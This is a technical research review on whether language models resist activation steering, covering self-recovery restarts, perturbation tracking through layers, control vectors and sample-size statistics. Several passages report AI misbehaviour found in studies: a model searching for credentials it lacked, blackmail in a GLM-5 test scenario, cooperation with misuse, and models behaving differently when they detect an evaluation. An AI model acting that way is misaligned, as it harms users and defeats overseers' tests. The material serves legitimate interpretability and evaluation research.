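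In 146 successful recoveries, the 26 latents were on average 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in 50 responses that had been good from the start. After the restart they were still 2.1 times as active. Only the first group went off-topic and restarted, so this comparison can't show whether the extra activity is related to going off-topic or to restarting. Off-topic responses that never restarted would be a better baseline. If the latents were just as active in those responses, their activity would indicate off-topic text but would do little to explain why a few responses recover.

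### The held-out questions

Because McKenzie and colleagues used the same 38 questions to find the latents and to test them, they repeated the ablation on 20 new ones. They report that it reduced ESR by 30% to 45% for both subsets of latents and for the full set. The published rates imply the following counts:

| Latents removed | Responses | Restarts | Successful restarts | Reduction in ESR rate |
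|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 239 | 23 | 12 (5.0%) | – |
| 18 more active off-topic | 239 | 13 | 8 (3.3%) | 33% |
| 8 more active on-topic | 240 | 11 | 7 (2.9%) | 42% |
| All 26 | 238 | 14 | 9 (3.8%) | 25% |

The stated range fits the two subsets but not the full set, where the reduction is only 25%. More importantly, that reduction is a drop from 12 successes to 9. A 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 4.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.4. Removing all the latents also appears to have a smaller effect than removing either subset, which is probably noise.

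Restarts fell more clearly than successes. Across the three ablations combined, the restart rate dropped from 9.6% to 5.3%, a difference of about two standard errors. The direction of the effect may well hold on new questions, but the held-out data provide very little information about its size. Reliably detecting a fall from 5.0% to 3.8% would require roughly 4,600 responses per condition, about as many as the main experiment had.

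### Producing more restarts without better corrections

A simple instruction can make restarts far more common. When McKenzie and colleagues told the model to stop and return to the task whenever it noticed it was off-topic, the share of steered Llama-3.3-70B responses with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the ESR rate rose from 3.8% to 14.8%.

Dividing the second pair of figures by the first gives a success rate per restart of 51% without the instruction and 47% with it. With the instruction, the model recovered about four times as often because it restarted about four times as often. The extra recoveries help anyone who wants the task done, but they aren't a sign that the model became better at resisting the vector.

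The researchers tried five other wordings, two of which named the latent that was distracting or steering the model. All of them helped Llama-3.3-70B, but the instruction about going off-topic helped most. This doesn't establish that detecting off-topic text matters more than having information about the vector, because the wordings also differ in the action they request. The best one is an instruction to stop and go back, while the two that name the latent are only instructions to ignore the distraction. Giving the best instruction to an unsteered model would also help, by showing how often it produces restarts when nothing is wrong.

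Fine-tuning similarly separated attempts from success. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic answers to their 38 questions, including some with a digression, an acknowledgement of it and a fresh start. In one, an explanation of how to add fractions turns to Roman aqueducts before returning to common denominators. They ignored the off-topic text when calculating the model's errors during training, so that it would learn to recover without learning to digress.

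The experiment varied the share of self-correction examples from 10% to 90% and recalibrated the steering strength for each trained model. The trained models restarted more often than before, but their restarts were no more likely to succeed. The recalibration makes this result more convincing because it means the trained models weren't simply facing weaker or stronger steering.

Fine-tuning can improve corrections without steering. Tsui reduced the shortfall in correcting a model's own errors by 76.0% with 5,306 training examples. But that measure depends on how often the final answer is right, so it can improve when a model attempts more corrections, even if each one is no more likely to succeed. The two results are therefore compatible. The vector may also limit the second attempt whatever the model has learned, or Llama-3.1-8B may already have been correcting as well as it could.

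A high restart rate is weak evidence of resistance without the success rate per restart. A model can learn to write "Wait, that's not right" as a pattern of text, and an instruction can make it do so more often.

### How the controls narrowed the claim

In an earlier version of their paper, McKenzie and colleagues presented ESR as evidence that Llama-3.3-70B monitors its own consistency. They described the 26 latents as off-topic detectors and the ablation as causal evidence for dedicated self-monitoring circuits. They also wrote that a deviation from expected activation patterns triggers the self-correction. In a March 2026 essay, Hodgeson similarly described a model that "caught itself", but also stressed that 73% of the effect remained after the ablation.

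The final version, from July 2026, adds the prefilling and matched-prefix experiments. McKenzie and colleagues now describe the restart as largely text-conditioned and treat the on-topic writing that follows as the main thing to explain. After comments from reviewers, they renamed the latents "self-correction-associated", because the labels are unreliable and about half the latents don't behave like off-topic detectors. They no longer take the instruction's effect as a sign of an existing monitoring circuit, and they present the fine-tuning result as the outcome of one training recipe.

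The ICML summary makes the same distinction for general readers, but the project page still describes the 26 latents as firing during off-topic content. Anyone citing ESR should check which version a claim comes from, especially if the claim is about a model detecting interference with its activations.

The revision shows the value of running controls. The case for resistance now depends heavily on the gap between 30.4 and 54.5, and nobody can say how much of that gap is real until someone repeats the comparison with the failed restarts included.

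## Following the perturbation through later layers

Scores for the model's text can't show whether part of the network counteracted the steering vector, because a good second attempt has several possible causes. An experimenter with access to the model's activations can look for this counteraction directly by tracking the vector's effect from the layer where it is added to the end of the network.

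### Measuring what is left of the vector

The method is the one already suggested for passive attenuation: run the model over one saved response with and without the vector, then subtract one residual stream from the other at every later layer ℓ:

δ_ℓ = h'_ℓ − h_ℓ

At the layer where the vector enters, this difference is exactly αv. Further on, its length ‖δ_ℓ‖ gives the size of the perturbation, and its projection on the injected direction shows how much of it still points the way the experimenter pushed:

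p_ℓ = δ_ℓ · v / ‖v‖

Each layer reads a rescaled copy of the stream, so it also helps to compute the projection after dividing each stream by its own length:

q_ℓ = (h'_ℓ/‖h'_ℓ‖ − h_ℓ/‖h_ℓ‖) · v / ‖v‖

Suppose the unsteered stream is (0, 8) and the added vector is (6, 0). The steered stream is then (6, 8), with a length of 10, so p = 6 and q = 0.6. Over the next few layers, the model adds (0, 11) to both streams, which become (0, 19) and (6, 19). The steered stream is now 19.9 long, so the projection in the copy that the next layer reads, q, has halved to 6/19.9, or about 0.3, while p is still 6. No layer reacted to the vector, since every layer added the same thing in both runs. Someone who plotted only q could easily mistake the drop in q for resistance.

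### Attenuation, rotation and compensation

The unscaled projection p changes only if a layer writes something different in the steered run. Let c be what the next layer adds without steering and c' what it adds with steering. Then

δ_ℓ₊₁ = δ_ℓ + (c' − c)

and the share of the projection that this layer removes is

r = −(c' − c) · v / (‖v‖ p_ℓ)

The same calculation works for a single attention head or MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), so it can show which components are responsible.

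A positive r is not enough to establish compensation. For example, if each layer removes 25% of the steering vector's remaining projection and 20% for random vectors of equal length, then after ten layers 6% of the steering vector's projection is left, compared with 11% for the random vectors. Both curves look like strong suppression, but most of the steering vector's loss would also have happened to a random vector.

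Later layers can also rotate the perturbation toward other directions. If δ goes from (6, 0) to (3, 5.2), its projection onto its original direction halves while its length stays at about 6. This may simply be how the model uses the signal, for example by converting a representation of London into a higher score for the word "London".

| | Length of perturbation | Projection on the vector | Random vectors of equal length |
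|---|---|---|---|
| Passive attenuation | Falls, at least relative to the stream | Falls, at least after rescaling | Lose about as much |
| Rotation | Can stay the same or grow | Falls | May rotate too |
| Compensation | Usually falls | Falls | Lose less |

Rotation and compensation are hard to tell apart by measurement alone, because both require a layer to write against the injected direction. It can help to steer the model as usual while holding the suspected components' outputs at their values from the unsteered run. The steering effect should grow if those components were compensating and shrink if they were carrying the signal in a new direction.

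The same measurements could help with the unexplained part of explicit ESR. An experimenter could compute r before and after the restart phrase in recovered responses, for both the steering vector and random vectors. If later layers begin to counteract the steering vector when the model returns to the task, r should rise after the restart more for the steering vector than for random vectors. If it doesn't, the on-topic text becomes a better explanation for the recovery.

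### From removed components to added vectors

Most of the evidence that networks compensate for interference comes from removing components. Researchers had already seen backup attention heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected they came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* found similar behaviour in a 7B Chinchilla model trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, the paper replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how much each of the other layers contributed to the score of the model's preferred next word.

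With the layer missing, a later attention layer contributed more to the preferred word's score, and late MLPs lowered that score less than they normally do. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* later showed that rescaling accounts for part of this kind of repair.

A toy model from *The Hydra Effect* helps to show why these results don't carry over to steering. A component normally outputs u, something changes its output to x, and a later component adds f, so that the total is

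y = x + f(x, u)

The researchers consider two rules that leave y unchanged when x is set to zero. Under erasure, f = −x, so the total, y, is always zero. Under self-repair, f is zero if x = u and equals u otherwise, so f replaces a missing output.

Now suppose that u is 5 and steering adds 3, so x = 8. Erasure gives a total of 0 with or without steering, so it cancels the component's normal output as well as the vector's effect. Self-repair gives 8 + 5 = 13, which is further from the normal total of 5 than the 8 it would be if nothing had reacted. To counteract the vector, the later component would need the rule f = u − x, which subtracts only the 3 that steering added.

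*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) comes closer to testing an added vector. It compares what neighbouring layers write during ordinary processing, with nothing removed. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the vector a layer wrote tended to point partly opposite to the one written by the layer just before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first wrote. The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Phi. In OLMo 7B, it was missing after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%, so the model learned it during pretraining.

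To find out whether the second layer was responding to the first, the researchers scaled the first layer's output before it reached the second layer. Doubling that output made the second layer oppose it more strongly, and the relationship was nearly linear. This is effectively a steering experiment, except that the model had just produced the added vector itself.

They then estimated how the next layer responds to a small push in each direction. The response is roughly λ times the push and is added to it, so the push disappears if λ is −1 and grows by half if λ is 0.5. The fifty strongest directions in the previous layer's output accounted for only about 15% of its variance. Many of them had a λ near −1, and another group had a λ near 0.5. The next layer was evidently removing some directions and strengthening others, rather than weakening all of them equally.

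These results complicate the search for resistance. Nearly three-quarters of the 4,096 directions had a negative λ, so random vectors will probably lose some of their projection too. A steering vector could also lose much more than a random one because it points in a direction that the next layer routinely removes, whether the concept comes from the experimenter or the prompt. Compared only with random vectors, that loss would look like compensation. Researchers could check for this by testing whether the layer removes just as much of the concept when ordinary text brings it up.

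Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering may need high strengths to overcome this correction, but they didn't test this idea or measure whether the correction weakens a steering vector's effect on the output.

### A perturbation that changes direction

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained Gemma 2 9B to report steering, then added concept vectors at layer 28 and tracked the difference between the steered and unsteered residual streams through layer 41, the last layer. They averaged the final-layer differences over the training concepts to get a shared "detection direction". For 18 concepts not in the training data, the cosine similarity between the perturbation and this direction rose steadily through these layers, from about 0.2 to about 0.75.

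They also tried to predict the final perturbation from the vector they had added, using an affine map:

predicted δ₄₁ = Av + b

Here A is a matrix that can turn and stretch the vector, and b is a fixed shift. They fitted the map on 140 concepts and tested it on 28 others, where its predictions had an average cosine of 0.85 with the actual perturbations. Simply rescaling the original vector gave 0.44.

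The lower figure, 0.44, is also the cosine between the original vector and the perturbation at the last layer, so only about a fifth of the perturbation's squared length (0.44²) still lay along the injected direction. The signal had mainly moved into other directions, and the model was using it to report the steering. Someone who tracked only the projection onto the original vector might wrongly conclude that the model had suppressed most of it. When the researchers skipped the layers in between and added the predicted perturbation directly at layer 41, the probability of a report was 0.503, almost the same as with normal steering (0.502). Adding the original vector there gave only 0.326.

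A prediction that was the same for every concept reached a cosine of only 0.31, which is puzzling. The best constant prediction should be close to the average perturbation, which the researchers defined as the detection direction, and new concepts had a cosine of about 0.75 with that direction. If the constant should score about 0.75, the affine map adds much less than the gap between 0.44 and 0.85 suggests. The rotation doesn't depend on this comparison.

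Fixing attention in layers 29 to 41 at its unsteered outputs lowered the probability of reporting a vector for anger from 0.723 to 0.393, close to the unsteered level of 0.348. This supports the view that these attention layers were carrying the signal. The test covered only three concepts and measured reports of steering, so it doesn't show whether the same layers strengthen or weaken the vector's effect on ordinary answers.

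The rotation doesn't seem to be a defence the model learned in training. An affine map fitted to the untrained model worked nearly as well, with a cosine of 0.79, although it led to a different final direction. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that detection didn't help the models resist, which fits their argument that the detection signal doesn't feed back to counteract the vector. They inferred this from the models' behaviour and didn't look for components that write against the vector.

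### When later layers restore the original value

In most steering experiments, nobody knows what a later layer's activations should be if the change carries through. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, avoided this problem by giving models long sequences of letters from simple random processes. Each process moves between hidden states, and the current state affects which letter comes next. A perfect predictor would track the probabilities of the hidden states, which together are called the belief state. The researchers could calculate the belief state exactly, and linear probes could read it from the activations of all six models tested.

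They steered the belief state at one layer towards a different value, leaving the letters unchanged, and checked whether later layers contained the next-letter probabilities implied by the new value. These probabilities usually persisted when they steered beyond roughly the first third of the network, but after earlier steering, later layers appeared to erase them and return to the original ones. The Gemma models didn't follow this pattern, and it was weaker for one of the four families of processes.

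The return to the original value, which Balcells and colleagues describe as apparent self-repair, could be recomputation rather than resistance. The original letters were still in the context, so layers after the edit could have derived the belief state from them again without any component detecting an error. Steering later leaves fewer layers that could repeat the calculation, which would explain why those changes persisted.

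A control with random vectors is also evidence against a response specific to the belief state. The researchers changed the beliefs without changing the next-letter probabilities, and compared this with adding a random vector of equal length. Later layers erased both kinds of change when the steering came early. They erased the random vector over a wider range of steering layers, but once the belief state had returned to its original value, it was more likely to stay there. The two measurements are not directly comparable, because the researchers knew the random direction exactly but had to estimate the belief direction with a probe, so this difference isn't good evidence that the models counteracted the belief vector in particular.

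In a steering study, this kind of repair is most likely when the prompt contains enough information to recalculate what the vector changed. An experimenter could test for it by editing the relevant part of the prompt to agree with the vector. If the vector's effect then survives, the model was probably recalculating the value from the original prompt.

### When a natural-sized edit does nothing

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* includes a state-tracking experiment where the correct downstream effect is known, because models write out each state of a system with known rules. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on sequences of moves, and part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. At layer 12, they changed the activation at the token for this bit to represent the opposite value, but left the written token unchanged. If the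 model uses the edited value, its next answer should be the result of applying the next move to that value.

In two versions of the task with different rules, the model's next answer followed the edited value 80% and 91% of the time. With equally complex edits in random directions, it did so about 2% of the time. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, so the edit hadn't simply pushed the model towards a particular output. Results were similar for Mistral-7B, at 93% and 94%.

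The change also usually persisted through later layers and later text. When the model continued writing on its own in the second version of the task, it followed the edited value at each of the next three steps about 86% of the time, even though the original value was still visible in the text.

The same edit left two other versions of the Qwen model at chance, one with no training on the task and one trained only on final answers. The hidden bit was perfectly readable from the edited token in all three versions, since it was written there, but these two hadn't learned to calculate the next state from it. Someone who saw only their results might have thought they resisted the edit.

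The researchers then turned to function vectors, which average the outputs of attention heads important for a task. They gave Qwen2.5-7B examples of turning verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B examples of translating English into Spanish. One set of prompts had correct examples, and the other had the answers shuffled. They tried to make each model do its task on a shuffled prompt by changing its activations at the last token.

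The table shows the gain in preference for the correct answer. A score of 1 equals the gain from copying in the activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer.

| Change at one layer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add the function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
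| Add another task's vector, at the same full length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Add a random vector, at the same full length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

"Natural size" is the distance between the model's own activations on the shuffled and correct prompts. The full-strength function vector was 77 times the typical natural size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. It worked in both models, but in Qwen another task's vector worked at least as well.

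Natural-sized vectors had almost no effect, more likely because this one activation is not enough to set the task than because later layers were cancelling them. Copying in the model's own activation from the correct prompt also did nothing, even though the model normally has that value at that point when it does the task. The model may keep the necessary information at other tokens, spread it over several layers or build it later. A researcher who tested only natural-sized vectors would have lacked this evidence and might have concluded that later layers were cancelling them.

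The effect sizes can also be explained without a correction mechanism that blocks small vectors but not large ones, which Patrawala and colleagues' suggestion about high steering strengths might lead one to expect. If the effect were proportional to the vector's length, shrinking the Qwen vector 77-fold would reduce its effect from 0.544 to 0.007, which is the measured value. For Llama, the same calculation predicts 0.032, which is within the 95% interval of −0.002 to 0.035.

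The researchers also added function vectors at their usual layer and subtracted them again later. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. They found no sign that the models had quickly turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task. However, if half of the vector has already gone, subtracting all of it pushes the model in the opposite direction, which could hide an effect that had moved into other directions. Subtracting only the remaining projection, p_ℓ, would be a fairer test.

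The function-vector results come from one task and one layer per model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there, so they don't show how often natural-sized edits fail. They do suggest a useful check before attributing such a failure to resistance. The experimenter can copy the model's own activation from a prompt that produces the behaviour into the same place. If that fails too, the experimenter needs to find where the model computes the behaviour before asking whether it resists the vector.

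## Choosing control vectors and deciding between the explanations

Steering the same model with other vectors takes much less work than following a perturbation through the network, and it often shows why an attempt failed without any analysis of later layers. Each control should use the same layer, strength, prompts and scoring as the vector under test.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
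|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length | An effect that any disturbance of this size would have | An effect that most meaningful directions share |
| Unrelated but meaningful vectors | An effect that most meaningful directions share | Confusion with a closely related concept |
| The reversed vector | Damage that doesn't depend on the sign | A vector with mixed content |
| A second vector for the concept, built another way | A flaw in one set of examples | A flaw that both sets share |
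| A vector optimised for the behaviour | The possibility that no vector of this length works at this layer | Success by forcing particular words |
| A positive control vector | A faulty set-up | A poor vector for the target behaviour |
| A prompt that elicits the behaviour | A model that can't produce it | Whether any single direction controls it |

### Random and unrelated vectors

Random vectors can change a model's behavior. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that steering in a random direction could raise the rate of harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%.

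An effect that even a random vector produces can also be mistaken for resistance. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards and away from a category of story event labelled "social", with one random direction as a control. At a strength of 16, the random direction alone lowered the social score by 6.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 11.2). Compared with that control, steering towards social events raised the score by 23.7 points, and steering away lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the rise was 17.1 points and the fall was 24.4, so without the control, someone could conclude that the model resisted the upward push more than the downward one. But a single random direction may not be typical, as the paper acknowledges.

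Judging whether a target vector stands out takes about 19 random vectors. If the target is no different from the random vectors, it has a one in 20 chance of ranking first among all 20. With five random vectors, that chance is one in six. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* used five for its main tests, which is enough to estimate an average effect but too few to judge a vector by its rank. For one analysis it also used ten covariance-matched random vectors, which point more often in directions where real data vary. These make a stricter comparison, because an ordinary random vector lies mostly in directions that the model may hardly use.

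Unrelated but meaningful vectors are an even stricter control. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic steered an early version of the model away from three concepts related to being tested or watched, and measured whether it misbehaved more. The "random" controls were contrastive vectors made from pairs of ordinary sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. All the vectors had a strength of 0.1, where 1.0 is the average activation length in the middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength that kept degenerate output negligible.

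Steering away from the three concepts moderately increased misaligned behaviour, with the largest effect on cooperation with misuse. The controls had smaller or non-significant effects. This pattern supports an effect specific to the three concepts, but a significant result for one vector and a non-significant result for another don't show that their effects differ, so a study has to test the difference directly.

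A replication on the open-weight model GLM-5 reportedly found that control vectors were much less neutral. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary by Smith, reports that a control made from two sentences about placing a book on a top or bottom shelf changed the rate of blackmail in a test scenario about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to none, and the model often stated that it was in an evaluation.

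The summary is second-hand, so its details should be treated with caution, but averaging controls could hide their effects. If one control raises a behaviour by 20 points and another lowers it by 20, their average effect is zero although neither is neutral. It is safer to report each control's effect separately and compare the target vector's effect with the full range.

Random vectors can also be too weak a control. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Qwen2.5-7B's function vector easily beat a random vector of equal length, but three other meaningful vectors worked at least as well. With only the random control, the effect would have looked specific to the function vector's own task.

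### Reversing the vector

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports that reversing a steering vector cleanly reversed its effect. The researchers steered a Llama model on 50 items with strengths from −12 to +12, at a layer where the residual stream's typical norm was 12.1. As strength increased, the rate of a "derailing" behaviour rose steadily from 0% to 4%, 16%, 40% (unsteered), 50%, 60% and 86%. The text stayed fluent at both extremes. At the top strength, derailing meant asking the user several clarifying questions.

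The paired test in that study also helps to rule out anti-steerable inputs. McNemar's exact test uses only the items whose label changed. At the highest strength, 23 more items showed the behaviour than without steering, and the p-value was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. This equals 2 × (½)²³, the value when 23 items change in one direction and none in the other. So no item lost the behaviour when steered towards it at that strength.

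Adding and subtracting the same vector can both reduce a behaviour, for different reasons. Anthropic took a transcript in which Claude Mythos Preview had searched for credentials it lacked, and steered with an SAE latent labelled "unsafe and risky code". Subtracting the latent's direction reduced the searching, and the model pursued the task by ordinary means. Adding it also reduced the searching, but the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering towards such a latent increased the unwanted action, while at higher strengths the model mostly refused.

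This reversal could easily pass for resistance, because the text was still readable when it happened. Anthropic suggests instead that these latents represent both the risky action and disapproval of it. If so, the vector itself pushes the model towards refusal, and the model isn't resisting it. The evidence for this is weak, though. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the latent all represented negative, intense emotions, but even the top three each had a cosine of only 0.13 with it, which accounts for less than 2% of its squared length. A better test would be to remove the part of the vector that overlaps with those emotion vectors and check whether the refusals stop.

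Reversing a vector can't show which end of the contrast is responsible for its effect. A vector from "automated grader" minus "human reviewer" might change behaviour by adding the first idea or by removing the second. A comment on *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* tested this with a separate vector for human grading. In one test, steering towards human grading with either vector reduced misaligned behaviour, which suggests that the human end was at least partly responsible.

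### A second vector, an optimised vector and a positive control

A second vector is most useful when it comes from different examples and a different method. If the first came from multiple-choice pairs, the second could come from written responses or an SAE latent. If only the instructions around the same questions change, both vectors may share a flaw, such as an unbalanced answer letter. The two vectors don't need a high cosine similarity, as Braun and colleagues' results showed, but both should pass the earlier checks on what they represent.

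An experimenter can also search for a vector that produces the behaviour directly. Let xᵢ be a set of training prompts and yᵢ written responses that show the behaviour. Gradient descent then looks for

v* = argmax Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, v), with ‖v‖ = c‖h‖

The condition keeps the vector at the chosen residual-norm fraction c. Without it, the search could succeed by making the vector longer. The vector it finds has to work on new prompts, with a judge that scores meaning, because the search may find a direction that merely promotes the words in the training responses. For example, the vector that *What Does Activation Steering Control?* built from gradients had a cosine of 0.33 with the ordinary contrastive vector, but 0.85 with the part of that vector that changed the scores of answer letters.

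If an optimised vector works on new prompts, a usable direction exists at that layer and strength. This doesn't rule out resistance to the original vector, because the search takes the later layers into account and could find a direction that avoids components that counteract the original. If the search fails, it is worth repeating from several starting points before concluding that no direction works.

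*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) shows why a 0% result needs a positive control. The study tested whether steering towards one behaviour also produced a second one. In Qwen3.5-9B without special fine-tuning, the second behaviour stayed at 0% at every layer and strength. Its vector might have been poor, or the judge might have missed the behaviour, so the researchers also steered with the second behaviour's own vector, which did produce it in that behaviour's own test setting. The 0% result is still imprecise because each setting had ten questions with one response each, and zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

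Researchers can create a positive control with a known answer by training a behaviour into a model. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to use Python type hints during evaluation but not in deployment. The researchers therefore knew exactly what successful steering should change, and type hints are easy to count.

Even then, the effect may be partial. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) steered a model with a trained marker of this kind, using vectors with 4%, 8% or 12% of the residual stream's norm at each of six layers. The researchers kept the setting with the largest effect that lowered accuracy by no more than five points. One vector lowered the marker from 98.2% to 76.0% of responses to test-like questions, and steering in the opposite direction raised it from 4.4% to 23.6% on ordinary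 chat prompts. A shift of about 20 points in a natural behaviour is therefore not by itself a sign of resistance.

The eliciting prompt is the simplest control. If a plain request for the behaviour produces it in nearly every response, the model can do it and the judge can recognise it. If the request fails too, steering results for that behaviour are weak evidence for or against resistance, because the model might lack the ability, or its training might suppress the behaviour however someone asks.

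### From patterns of results to explanations

It is best to read the next table from the top, since each row assumes that the problems above it have been dealt with.

| Pattern of results | Leading explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The positive control fails too | Faulty code, layer, strength or scoring | Repair the set-up |
| No prompt elicits the behaviour | The model can't or won't produce it, or the judge misses it | Read responses by hand, then consider another behaviour |
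| One vector fails and another for the same concept works | The first vector was poor | Discard the first vector |
| The target vector does no better than random or unrelated vectors | General disturbance | Rebuild the vector, or try a lower strength |
| Both signs lower the behaviour in readable text | Mixed content, a ceiling or general disturbance | Compare the responses and the random controls |
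| Contrastive vectors fail and an optimised one works on new prompts | The contrastive vectors missed a usable direction | Check that the optimised vector doesn't just force certain words |
| All validated vectors fail for one behaviour, but positive controls work | No usable linear direction, or resistance | Use the tests below |
| The vector works on neutral prompts but not where the task opposes it | Resistance, a lower starting rate, or a direction that suits only neutral prompts | Match the starting rates and rebuild the vector on the opposing prompts |

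The last row is stronger evidence of resistance than the one above it, because a vector's success on neutral prompts means a usable direction exists, at least for those prompts. If a vector has only passed checks on activations and has never changed the text, the model may instead represent the behaviour in a form that no fixed vector can reproduce.

Four tests help to separate resistance from the lack of a usable direction:

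| Test | If the model resists | If no single direction works |
|---|---|---|
| Build a vector for each cluster of similar prompts | The vectors still fail where the task opposes them | Some of the vectors work |
| Optimise a vector, then try new prompts | It may work by avoiding the counteraction | It works mainly on its training prompts |
| Hold suspected later components at their unsteered outputs | The target effect grows, more than for unrelated vectors | Little changes |
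| Score successive parts of each response | The behaviour may appear and then stop | The behaviour hardly appears at all |

Holding the later components fixed is the most informative of these tests because the two explanations predict clearly different results. It can still miss resistance if the experimenter holds the wrong components fixed. It can also make the text unreadable by removing information the model needs, so the experimenter should check that the share of readable outputs stays about the same.

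The cluster test can also mislead if every prompt in a cluster contains the same instruction against the behaviour. The activations with and without the behaviour may then hardly differ, in which case the vector will be mostly noise and its failure to steer the model will not be evidence of resistance. Checking the vector's agreement on new pairs from the same cluster would catch this.

### How many responses, vectors and prompts

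Explicit ESR occurred in 3.8% of steered responses from Llama-3.3-70B, so studying it takes large samples. If the true rate is 4%, 74 responses give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and estimating the rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,500. Comparing two conditions can take more. The table gives the number of independent responses needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level.

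| Rates to tell apart | Responses per condition |
|---|---|
| 4% and 1% | About 420 |
| 4% and 2% | About 1,140 |
| 4% and 3% | About 5,300 |

Responses are rarely independent, however. One vector may cause restarts often and another never, and the same goes for prompts. If each vector contributes m responses, and ρ is the correlation between responses from the same vector, then n responses carry about as much information as

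n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, 4,800 responses from 48 vectors are worth only about 810. The same number from 480 vectors is worth about 3,300. Adding vectors therefore usually improves a study more than adding responses for each vector.

Prompts can matter as much as vectors. McKenzie and colleagues collected 4,877 responses from Llama-3.3-70B using 38 questions, or about 128 per question. If responses to the same question had a correlation of just 0.01, the margin of error on the 3.8% rate would grow from about 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, before accounting for clustering by vector.

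The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws whole groups of data and recalculates the result. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* redrew whole groups of items that shared a social setting and behaviour. A recovery study should redraw both vectors and prompts, since each response comes from one vector and one prompt. With only a few vectors, the intervals still tend to be too narrow.

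Control vectors need their settings chosen on held-out examples just as the target vector does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* searched 33 combinations of layers and strength for each direction and sign. If the target vector gets that search and a random vector gets one fixed setting, even a useless target will tend to outperform the random vector. Both need the same search on one set of prompts and the same test on another.

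Testing many strengths also increases the chance of a false finding. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* used Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more comparisons. At a strength of 4, the 95% intervals for both directions excluded zero, but the corrected p-values were 0.0549, so neither counted as an effect.

A claim that steering had no effect, or that two models are equally steerable, needs an equivalence test. The experimenter first sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The claim is supported if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin, so an interval that includes zero but extends beyond the margin is not enough. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

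The choice of margin can decide the result. Wu and colleagues' interval for the trend in steerability with model size is roughly −0.04 to +0.66 per doubling when converted to a 90% interval. That would pass with a margin of 1 but fail with a margin of 0.5, so researchers need to justify their margin before they have the results.

### A worked study, from failed vector to verdict

In this invented study, a team wants to know whether an 8B chat model resists steering towards criticism. In each prompt, a user describes a plan, such as opening a café, and asks either for comments (neutral prompts) or only for support (encouragement prompts).

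The team starts with a contrastive vector from multiple-choice pairs. On 40 neutral prompts with ten responses each, the rate of criticism rises from 12% to 15%, and the standard error of the increase is 2.4 points. Nineteen random vectors of equal length average 14%, and seven of them exceed 15%, so the contrastive vector has no detectable effect beyond that of a random vector.

The positive control is a vector that switches English to French. It raises the share of French responses from 0% to 91% at the same layer and strength, so the set-up can produce a steering effect. The model is also able to criticise, since 94% of responses contain criticism when the eliciting prompt simply asks for flaws in the plan.

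The team then examines the vector. On pairs not used to build it, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the vector is only 0.09, and the critical answer was B in 80% of the original pairs. So the team builds a second vector from written responses with and without criticism. It chooses the layer and strength on ten neutral prompts, then tests the vector on 30 new prompts of each kind, with 20 responses per prompt:

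| Vector | Criticism on neutral prompts | Criticism on encouragement prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 2% |
| Second criticism vector | 58% | 14% |
| Second criticism vector, reversed | 4% | 0% |
| Range of 19 random vectors | 9–18% | 1–4% |
| Range of 10 unrelated meaningful vectors | 8–21% | 1–5% |

No condition has more than 3% broken text. The second vector clearly works, so the first one failed because it was poor.

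A new puzzle replaces the old one. The vector adds 46 percentage points on neutral prompts but only 12 on encouragement prompts, which looks like resistance where the task opposes it. However, the encouragement prompts also start much lower. If steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, as *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* predicts, the fair comparison is

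neutral: ln(0.58/0.42) − ln(0.12/0.88) ≈ 2.32

encouragement: ln(0.14/0.86) − ln(0.02/0.98) ≈ 2.08

The same gain of 2.32 would have taken the encouragement prompts to 17%, close to the observed 14%. The remaining gap is 0.24, with a standard error of about 0.35 even before allowing for clustering, so the true gap could be zero or quite a large loss. About 70% of the uncertainty comes from the 2% starting rate, which is based on 12 responses out of 600.

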